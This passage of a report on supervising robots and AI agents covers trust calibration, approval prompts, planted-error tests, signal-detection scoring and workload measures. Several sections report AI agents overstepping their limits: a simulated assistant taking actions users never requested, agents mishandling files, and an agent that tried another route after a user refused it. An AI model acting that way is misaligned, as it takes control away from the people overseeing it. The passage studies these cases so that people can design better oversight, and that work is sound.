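The companies also limit how long people work. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus a 30-minute lunch. Tesla's shifts have 7.5 hours of active work, two mandatory 15-minute breaks and lunch. Aurora's shifts last 12 hours, with breaks that staff must take away from their desks. None of the letters contains evidence that one pattern keeps people more alert than another.

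The senator's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance. A California bill, *SB 1246*, proposed a mandatory staffing ratio for driverless passenger services. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, but have since loosened the rule. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but the workload depends on how often the vehicles request help and how long each response takes. A rule that capped the time staff are busy, or the time a vehicle waits for a response, would address the workload directly.

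Quick answers can also be wrong. The senator's report cites federal crash investigators, who found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's suggestions, but this one acted on the incorrect information.

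## Helping the supervisor trust the robot the right amount

A busy supervisor can't check everything, so they must decide which of the robot's actions to leave unchecked. Trust guides much of that decision, but it only helps if it matches what the robot can do. A display that makes people trust a poor robot more does harm, so Lee and See advise designing for "appropriate trust not greater trust."

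### Too much trust and too little

Lee and See illustrate over-trust with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew kept relying on an automated navigation system after it had malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate under-trust with some paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

In the tool room, a supervisor who trusts the robot too much accepts grasps without looking at them, while one who trusts it too little takes over the arm whenever it pauses. Taking over this often wastes time and can make things worse, as it did when novices steered a simulated robot into a narrow passage.

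A supervisor's trust can also match the robot's average performance but be wrong for each type of object. Suppose the robot grasps 98% of metal tools correctly but only 60% of glass jars, and four out of five objects are tools and the rest are jars. Its overall success rate is about 90%. A supervisor who expects 90% from every grasp will waste time checking tools and won't check jars carefully enough. Lee and See therefore want trust to be specific, differing between the robot's functions and changing with the situation. An interface can support this by showing "glass jars: 6 of the last 10" beside a proposed grasp instead of one overall score.

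General suspicion of automation is no substitute for trusting it the right amount. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

### From trust to reliance

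People also weigh trust against confidence in their own skill. In the studies that Lee and See review, people with high self-confidence and little trust in the automation tended to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence and high trust tended to leave the work to the automation. Effort also affects the choice, so a supervisor who trusts the robot may still drive it by hand because the automatic sequence takes too long to set up.

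Reliance in turn affects trust, because people learn about a robot mainly by letting it work. Two supervisors might start with almost the same opinion of the tool-room robot. One lets it fetch the drill, sees it succeed and gives it more to do. The other takes over the driving and so never sees how the robot performs on its own. After a week, the first may rely on the robot for everything and the second may not rely on it at all. Lee and See think this kind of feedback may explain why people differ so much in how they use the same automation. An interface could help the second supervisor by showing, while they drive, what the robot would have done.

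A supervisor who relies on the robot for everything may miss its failures. People whose only job is to monitor automation detect almost all its failures, but they miss more when they also have other tasks. In one flight simulation, people were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures after it had handed engine monitoring back to them for 10 minutes.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow a system's advice. Such a count records only reliance, so a study that reports calibrated trust may not have measured trust.

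### What each control does to trust

Some experiments suggest that people trust a robot more if they can change what it does. In *Do it my way!* (2023), 17 people used a simulated robot that feeds its user, and rated it more trustworthy the more control they had over its behaviour. In *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes* (2021), online participants watched videos of a robot, described its mistakes in words, and moved from distrust to trust after it fixed those mistakes. But the instructions appear to have suggested "distrust" or "completely distrust" as ratings, so the size of the change means little. Neither experiment shows that people's trust matched the robot's ability.

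A large number of corrections does not prove that a supervisor distrusts the robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found strong evidence that people correct a robot more when they trust it more, although the researchers had expected the opposite. People corrected a highly competent robot readily, but often waited until an incompetent one was clearly about to fail. The paper attributes this to people holding a good robot to a higher standard.

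People can feel in control of a system that asks their permission even if they block few of its unwanted actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated software assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group reviewed every action, a second reviewed only the actions that an automatic reviewer referred to them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance. All three groups reported feeling a high level of control, but the group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that reviewed every action.

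The case for giving the supervisor a working stop is based on reasoning rather than experiments. Trust matters when a person has something to lose, and a stop limits the loss. A cautious supervisor can therefore rely on the robot enough to learn how well it performs. But a stop can also lead the supervisor to trust the robot too much if they forget how far it travels before halting.

The closest evidence concerns robots and software that don't respond. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026), 22 people each worked with two wheeled robots, and the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. One participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, one person refused several requests from an AI agent, which then tried another approach, and the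 person couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. A robot should therefore confirm each stop and each refusal on the screen, for example with "Arm stopped" or "Hammer off limits until you lift the ban".

### Joystick, touchscreen and one click

García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators*, measured workload and trust at three levels of control. Twenty people in Bristol used a robot arm in Genoa to swab a surface, a common maintenance job in nuclear plants. They steered the arm with a joystick, moved a finger on a touchscreen for it to follow, or clicked once and watched it play back the whole movement.

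| Measure | Joystick | Touchscreen | One click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 5.38 min | 2.50 min | Not compared |
| Coverage of a curved path | 84.1% | 90.7% | Not compared |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 52 | 43 | 31 |
| Inferred trust, relative to touchscreen | +0.06 | 0 | +0.04 |
| 95% interval for that difference | 0.01 to 0.11 | – | −0.01 to 0.09 |

The paper's text reports the highest trust for one-click supervision, but the statistics don't support this. The joystick has the highest trust estimate, and its lead over the touchscreen is statistically significant. One-click supervision has a smaller lead over the touchscreen, with an interval that includes zero. The paper doesn't directly test one-click supervision against the joystick. It also lists as supported the hypothesis that the touchscreen would earn more trust than the joystick, although the joystick's estimate is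 higher.

The paper's trust figures are also inconsistent. It gives a 94% probability that the joystick's lead is above zero, but its 95% interval for that lead is entirely above zero, which implies a probability of at least 95%.

The trust scores are estimates from a statistical model, not people's own ratings. The model inferred trust from task performance and bodily signals (skin conductance, blinking and facial temperature). These signals also change with stress and effort, and the researchers also used them to build their index of mental load. The link they found between lower load and higher trust may therefore come partly from the method.

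The workload result is firmer, because it comes from a standard questionnaire that people answered after each condition. But García Cárdenas and colleagues included the one-click mode to show how low workload could go, and did not propose it for real use. The mode works only when the whole job is known in advance. They also didn't vary the arm's reliability, so the experiment can't show whether people trusted the arm the right amount.

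### Showing the robot's guess, confidence or reasons

In shared control, a person steers while the robot guesses their goal and adds its own movement towards it. With *a* as the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1, the arm's movement is:

- movement = (1 − *a*) × person's command + *a* × robot's command

The robot takes more control of the arm as its confidence grows. If it has confidently chosen the wrong bottle, the person feels the arm pull away without knowing why.

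In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people the robot's guess helps. Twenty-five people used a robot to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling on a cluttered table. They tried four kinds of feedback: a box around the robot's best guess, boxes around all the candidates with confidence scores, a voice naming the best guess, and a voice that also gave confidence scores. They also used shared control without feedback, and a plain joystick.

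With every kind of feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often than without feedback. The four kinds did not differ significantly on either measure. Only the single box in the recycling task raised trust significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. In the shelf task, the single box raised average trust from 4.40 to 5.28, but this increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A designer who chose among these displays by trust ratings alone might therefore have rejected three that improved coordination.

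People's preferences depended on how cluttered the scene was. In the shelf task, 52% liked the full set of confidence scores best and 24% preferred the single box. In the more cluttered recycling task, 16% preferred the scores and 48% the single box. On a crowded bench, it therefore makes sense to outline only the object the robot has chosen and show the alternatives on request. Belsare and colleagues studied people who steered the robot continuously, so someone who reads a plan before approving it may find the scores more useful.

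Knowing how reliable a source is can help people decide how much to rely on it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which brighter displays marked the more reliable sources, and people gave those sources more weight. In another, pilots who knew that a tool for predicting aircraft movements sometimes erred divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data.

Other displays raised trust without giving people a better reason for it. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. In target detection experiments, more realistic images made people trust the computer's cues more and rely on them more. A smooth animation of the robot's arm could have the same effect, since it looks just as convincing when the drill's position is a guess. The preview could use a dashed outline for any object whose position is uncertain, so that the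 picture doesn't look more precise than the robot's estimate.

Explanations also have drawbacks. Lee and See recommend showing intermediate results in a form people can follow, and simplifying the algorithm where possible. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes do better overall because people know when to rely on it, but they leave this as a question for research. The answer probably depends on how often the supervisor's judgement affects the result.

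### How trust falls and recovers

A fault lowers trust gradually, with the largest effect at the start, and trust also recovers gradually. Lee and See report that an exponential curve describes the change well. Suppose a dropped drill lowers a supervisor's trust by 20 points out of 100, and half of the remaining loss disappears with every five successful tasks. Trust is still 10 points below its original level after five tasks and 5 points below after ten. If the fault remains, trust keeps falling until people understand it and learn to work around it.

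The predictability of a robot's errors matters as much as their size. In experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one. A supervisor can allow for a robot that always places the drill 3 cm too far left, but not for one that misses by 1 cm in a random direction. An error message that gives the cause, such as "glare from the lamp", may let the supervisor predict the next failure.

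People trust automation less if it starts badly and then improves than if it is reliable from the start. Those who have switched to manual control may not notice the improvement, so after a repair, the robot could show the supervisor its new skill on a task where failure does no harm.

Trust can also recover when it shouldn't. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's ratings of a robot that helps with bathing fell when it first made errors, then returned almost to their original level even though the errors continued. The researchers don't know why, but suggest people may have seen the errors as minor.

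Simulations can't establish how people react. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, programmed software agents with rules for gaining and losing trust. The scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust score, 73.2, although only 33.4% of tasks succeeded. The most productive scenario produced the lowest, 38.2. These scores follow from the model's rules and don't show how much real supervisors would trust a failing robot. The model's results fell within the range from studies of people for only four of eight factors that influence trust.

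### Enough trust for the task

Many researchers have looked for ways to repair trust after a robot makes an error, with mixed results. Webb and Hunt cite a review in which no method was clearly the best. Apologies worked better soon after the error, and explanations worked less well after serious errors.

Webb and Hunt propose aiming for sufficient trust instead, which they call "satisficing". The amount needed depends on the task. If people trust the robot too little, a team can build or repair that trust, or give people more control so that the task requires less of it. If people trust the robot more than its abilities justify, the robot or a colleague should reduce that trust with a timely warning about the robot's limits.

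Suppose the tool-room robot has just dropped a jar. The supervisor may still trust it enough to let it pick up a wrench. For the next jar, the robot could ask for approval or let the supervisor steer the gripper, without first trying to regain the supervisor's trust. This has a clear advantage over an apology, which might restore trust that the robot hasn't earned.

The hardest part of the proposed framework is measuring trust during a mission without interrupting people. In the experiment with 22 people, changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Comparing movements might help with a firefighter who walks beside a robot, but not with a supervisor at a screen in the next room. The framework also lowers autonomy for risky tasks, which designers can adopt now because it doesn't require measuring trust.

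### Do approval prompts keep people alert or teach them to click?

Approval prompts are meant to keep supervisors involved, but they may also train them to click "accept". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest experiment on this, which used a software agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use an AI coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

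An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943, an increase of less than one percentage point.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making the automatic check the default in its product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The fall over time may be partly because people who click quickly see more prompts and so were more likely to reach 50. But these limitations probably don't fully explain a catch rate of only 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands.

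Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

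The best evidence that people push back when a request warrants it is that Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, though they approve 97% of requests for single commands. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, which reports Anthropic's figures from February 2026, full automatic approval rises from 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among experienced ones, but interruptions also rise, from 5% to 9% of turns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this as a sign that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

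For robots, the strongest evidence in favor of approval prompts is still a 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues, in which people performed best when the system needed their consent before acting.

Yan's experiment complicates both positions. People who were asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's test. They answered only 18 prompts in a short session, and each prompt described the action in plain language. The group with standing rules saw fewer prompts, about 11 on average, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. So asking people fewer questions doesn't necessarily make them answer more carefully. The comparison is imperfect, because the group with rules saw only the kinds of action they had set to "ask", and Yan recruited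 some of its members later.

The two sides are mostly describing different kinds of prompt. People do seem to learn to click through a long series of similar requests about technical details. Earlier research on security warnings, summarised in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), also found that people accept familiar-looking dialogs out of habit, although a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. The evidence that a few well-explained questions keep people alert is weaker. A user who rejects a plan may have changed their mind, and nobody has shown that the rejected 39% were the bad plans.

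For the tool room, this favours asking the supervisor once about the plan for all five tools and again before any action the robot can't undo, while software checks the routine movements. The supervisor also needs work that exercises their judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the job without the AI. It also suggests checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since one who stops asking has probably stopped reviewing. These proposals haven't been tested on robot supervisors, but regular practice is worth trying because 10 minutes of manual monitoring improved people's later checks in the flight simulation.

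## Testing the interface before people depend on it

In the test with Anthropic's coding agent, the researchers planted a dangerous command so they could count how often people refused it. A team that builds a robot interface can run the same kind of test before anyone depends on the robot.

### The procedure

1. List the errors that the supervisor must catch. In the tool room, these include a drill 3 cm out of place, pliers missing from the world model, a hammer labelled as a wrench, and a grasp that will push a jar off the bench. Beside each error, write down what on the screen reveals it. If nothing does, the team has found a fault in the interface without running a test.
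2. Plant the errors in realistic runs. Take proposals recorded from the real robot, alter a few and leave the rest alone. If the supervisor accepts a planted error, the software must prevent the robot from carrying it out.
3. Record what each supervisor looked at, what they did and when. Timing needs a fixed starting point. In their simulated tunnels, Jiang and colleagues measured every intervention against the moment when the robot had been stuck at the planned failure point for 10 seconds.
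4. Find out why each miss happened, and fix the interface. A supervisor who never looked at the jar needs a more prominent warning. One who looked and saw nothing wrong needs a better picture, and one who noticed too late needs more time or a faster control.
5. Repeat with new people and new errors, because the first group now knows what to look for.

Before the full runs, the team can do a check that takes less effort: testing whether people understand the display. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey on driving robots remotely over rough ground, proposes measuring the share of displays that people interpret correctly. In the tool room, the team could show people still pictures of the screen and ask what the robot will do next.

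The list should include things that the robot fails to report. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays and overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. When a robot fails to detect a pair of pliers on the bench, the supervisor has no outline to check, as there would be if it reported a wrench that wasn't there.

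Planted errors must also look like real ones. Many airports project pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags to test the security staff. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If every planted error shows a drill exactly 10 cm to the left of its true position, supervisors will learn to recognize that offset instead of learning to spot real errors.

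### A pass condition for each control

No standard sets these limits. The values below suit the tool room, and another team would have to derive its own from what its robot can tolerate.

| Control | What to measure | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Position correction | Time taken, and remaining error at the grasp point | 95% of corrections end within 2 cm and take under 15 seconds |
| Task deletion | What happens to the tasks that depended on the deleted one | The software repairs, removes or pauses every one before the robot reaches it |
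| Approval | Bad proposals rejected and good ones accepted | At least 90% of each |
| Stop | Time from the visible start of the hazard until the robot is still | Under 2 seconds in 95% of trials, with no fall and no dropped object |
| Handback | Whether the robot completes its next task without using an old plan or pose | 95% succeed, and no old plan ever runs |

The 2 cm limit is the gripper's tolerance, and it applies at the grasp point so that it also covers errors in rotation. An average would hide failures, since corrections with an average error of 1.5 cm can still include many with errors above 2 cm. The test should also include objects whose positions are already correct, to find out whether people make them wrong.

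The arm must stop before it reaches the nearest object it could hit. If it moves at 0.25 m/s and the object is 50 cm away, it must stop within 2 seconds. The log should record the time the supervisor takes to press the button separately from the time the robot then takes to stop, because the two delays need different remedies.

Automated tests can cover almost all of task deletion by deleting random tasks from thousands of simulated lists and checking the results. Tests with people are then needed only to find out whether supervisors understand the repair that the software offers.

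### Telling a careful supervisor from one who rejects everything

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell bad proposals from good ones from how readily that person rejects proposals, which a simple score combines. Here, rejecting a bad proposal is a hit, accepting a bad one is a miss, and rejecting a good one is a false alarm. The definitions are worth checking before comparing figures, because some papers use these labels differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice.

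Let *H* be the share of bad proposals that the supervisor rejects and *F* the share of good ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is about 0.84 and *z*(0.1) is about −1.28. The two measures are:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

A sensitivity of 0 means that the person can't tell the proposals apart. A positive criterion means that the person is reluctant to reject, and a negative one that they reject readily. Suppose three supervisors each review the same 100 proposals, 10 of them bad:

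| Supervisor | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 89 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Suspicious | 9 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 27 | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| Hasty | 3 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 91 | 1.49 | 1.27 |

The suspicious supervisor has the best hit rate but can barely tell good grasps from bad ones. The hasty supervisor is correct most often but lets through seven of the ten bad grasps. Someone who accepted every grasp without looking would make 90 correct decisions, one more than the careful supervisor. So neither the hit rate nor the number of correct decisions is enough on its own.

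*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) also argues that a test of people who check AI-written text rewards suspicion if it counts only the errors they catch. It recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors. The tool-room equivalent is a sound grasp that looks odd, such as lifting the hammer by its head because a box covers the handle.

If a supervisor catches all 10 bad proposals, *z* becomes infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one trial, which changes the hit rate from 10 out of 10 to 10.5 out of 11, or 95.5%.

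Low sensitivity and a wrong criterion need different fixes. Low sensitivity suggests that the screen doesn't distinguish good proposals from bad ones clearly enough. If sensitivity is high but the criterion is wrong, the supervisor may have misjudged the stakes or find rejecting too much trouble. The right criterion depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If every rejection adds two minutes for a new plan and a bad grasp wastes ten, rejecting saves time on average when the chance of a bad grasp is above 20%. If a bad grasp wastes 100 minutes, the threshold is 2%.

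### How many planted errors a claim needs

Ten planted errors are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to prove that an interface is good. A supervisor who catches 8 of 10 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Even if the supervisor catches all 10, we can be 95% confident only that the rate exceeds 74%.

For a stronger claim, start with the rate you want to rule out. If the true catch rate were 95%, the chance of catching 59 independent errors in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A run of 59 without a miss therefore lets the team say with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 95%. For any target rate *p*, the number of errors needed is ln(0.05) / ln(*p*), rounded up. Allowing one miss requires a larger test:

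| Catch rate to show, with 95% confidence | Errors needed with no misses | Errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

Before the test starts, the team has to choose the row and the number of misses allowed. The smallest test also often fails good interfaces. If supervisors catch 99% of errors on average, they would pass the 59-error test, which allows no misses, only 55% of the time. They would pass the 93-error test, which allows one miss, 76% of the time.

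The table assumes that the trials are independent. Showing the same misplaced drill 59 times tests only one error, and showing 59 different errors to one person supports a claim only about that person. The best test of supervisors in general would show one error to each of 59 people. It is easier to recruit twelve people and show each of them five errors, but someone who misses one error is more likely to miss another, so the result is less certain than the table implies.

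The count restarts after each change to the interface. Repeating the test also makes a lucky pass more likely. If the true catch rate is exactly 95% and the team runs the 59-error test ten times, the chance of catching all 59 errors at least once is about 39%. The team should therefore use small tests to improve the interface and save the large one for the version it intends to release.

### Why people catch fewer errors when errors are rare

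A test with 10 bad proposals in every 100 will probably overstate how well people catch errors with the interface if the real robot errs once in 1,000. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searched for targets in pictures. When the share of pictures with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

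*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "nothing there" (a shift in criterion), but their ability to tell whether a target was present (sensitivity) did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in criterion, so the average may be exaggerated, but Caruso and colleagues expect future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

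If the careful supervisor's sensitivity stays at 2.12 but the criterion moves from 0.22 to 1, the calculated catch rate drops from 80% to about 52%. The supervisor can still tell good from bad as well as before, but now wants more evidence before rejecting anything.

Experiments with automation mostly fit this pattern. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people accepted more of a model's false alarms as the model became more accurate. In the 96-person experiment, however, people detected failures about equally well whether a display was 70%, 85% or 95% reliable, but even 95% reliability means frequent errors. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) gave 73 people a 40-minute session in which the automation failed only twice. Just 34% caught its one miss, and 67% caught its one false alarm.

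Testing at a realistic error rate takes a long time. If each review takes 20 seconds and one proposal in 10 is bad, getting through 59 planted errors takes about 3.3 hours. If one in 100 is bad, it takes about 33 hours. A team that doesn't have time for this should treat the result of its shorter test as an upper limit.

### Planting errors on the job

Another option is to keep planting errors after the robot goes into service, as airports do with security screeners. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system aimed to put a planted item in 2.9% of the images. About 100 planted items per person were enough for a rough comparison between screeners, if the items weren't too easy to detect. Decisions with consequences for an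 individual, such as compulsory retraining, needed more than 200 on average. A tool-room supervisor who reviews 100 proposals per shift, two of them planted, would need 50 shifts to see 100 planted errors.

Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in tests where people tried to smuggle real items past them, but the planted-image scores overestimated everyone's performance in those tests. The average catch rate in the smuggling tests was 79%, lower than for planted images. A robot team should therefore run some physical tests too, for example by having a colleague move the drill after the scan without telling the operator.

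Planted errors can also improve detection, because they make errors seem more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for two kinds of letter. In one experiment, 80% of the planted trials contained one letter and 20% the other. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter planted more often, but the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other was not significant. Planting only misplaced drills may therefore do little to help people detect mislabelled hammers.

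Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss a planted target. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the shift in criterion, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Giving feedback on planted errors but not on routine approvals would be consistent with both.

### Comparing measures of workload

The team also has to measure workload, and it can choose among four main methods.

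| Method | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, such as the NASA Task Load Index | The person's own rating, usually after the task | Reduces a whole session to one remembered impression |
| Secondary task, such as answering a tone | How much capacity the main job leaves free | Adds to the work it measures |
| Eye tracking | Where the person looks, and pupil size | Looking at something doesn't mean noticing it |
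| Bodily signals, such as heart rhythm or brain activity | Continuous changes, without interrupting the person | Stress and movement change them too |

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure mental workload. In the review *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, 14 of the 19 studies that measured mental workload relied mainly on a questionnaire.

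Different measures of workload do not always agree. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2014), in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, measured workload in several ways in 150 people who worked with simulated unmanned vehicles. Several of the measures responded to harder tasks, but the researchers found no common factor behind them. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, warn that different measures may not correspond well, especially for an individual.

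The correlation between the NASA questionnaire and variation in heart rhythm is typically between 0.10 and 0.30, according to *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding*. At 0.30, one measure accounts for 9% of the variation in the other. The study found higher correlations, from 0.64 to 0.79, but attributes them largely to pooling data from three very different levels of crowding. If both measures rise between a half-empty room and a packed one, they will correlate across the pooled data even if they rank people's strain differently within each room.

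A single measure of workload can also mislead. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers taking over from automation, drivers who also did a memory task rated their mental demand, effort and frustration lower than drivers who did not. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes a video-game experiment in which players' pupils were widest at moderate difficulty, so a narrow pupil could mean the game was too easy or too hard.

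A sensible way to start comparing two interfaces is to give the same people a questionnaire after they use each one. A secondary task can then show whether the interface with the lower workload rating leaves them more spare capacity. Eye tracking is most useful for explaining misses, because it shows whether the supervisor looked at the jar. The evidence doesn't support using a bodily signal alone to decide that a particular supervisor is overloaded.

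### Comparing trust ratings with what people do

Trust questionnaires seem to measure something consistent. In *Under pressure*, a driving simulation, several trust scales gave consistent results, and drivers who took back control after a failure reported lower trust. But wording and timing affect the answers. Webb and Hunt cite research showing that people interpret the questionnaires' words differently and find some items ambiguous. According to *How Can I Trust You?*, earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether early or late failures harm trust more, and one explanation is that they measured trust differently.

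A more serious problem is that trust can rise because people miss failures. In the 40-minute session with two failures, trust rose among people who didn't notice them and fell among those who did. A team that used high trust as a pass condition would have favored an interface that let failures go unnoticed.

Measuring how often people accept the robot's proposals avoids this problem if the log separates good proposals from bad. In one experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an aid's advice 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, so they could only partly tell good advice from bad.

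### What laboratory studies leave out

Most published experiments recruit whoever is available. *MultiPhysio-HRC* (2025), a set of bodily measurements from people working with an industrial robot, covers 55 people, 48 of them men, with an average age of 28. Most came from the researchers' own facility. Such people may learn a new interface faster than a warehouse supervisor would.

Test sessions usually last an hour or two, which is too short for habits to form. Missing an error is harmless when the robot is simulated, so people may take less care than they would beside a real arm. Errors are also often far too common in tests. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, for example, half of all trials contained a mine. When an experiment repeats one type of error, such as a misplaced cup, people can learn where to look.

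Testing only a few experts is another weakness, because real supervisors will become experts. If all five experts in a study catch an error, the result shows with 95% confidence only that more than 55% of such experts would catch it.

A long field trial could show how people behave once the interface is no longer new to them. Research on cars offers a hint. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* found that over repeated drives with a reliable system, trust rose slightly at first and then levelled off. When the system failed at the end of the last drive, 19 of the 22 drivers intervened only after passing a speed limit sign, and two hit an obstacle.

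For the tool room, a useful trial would last at least six months and cover every shift, including the supervisors who join halfway through. The team would plant a few errors each day and compare the catch rates in the first and last months. It would also have to keep replacing the planted errors, because supervisors might learn to recognise them. At the airport, catch rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just memorised the images.

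The team has to time the emergency stop in a simulator or with the real robot in an empty room, because a hazard serious enough to test it could endanger people working nearby.
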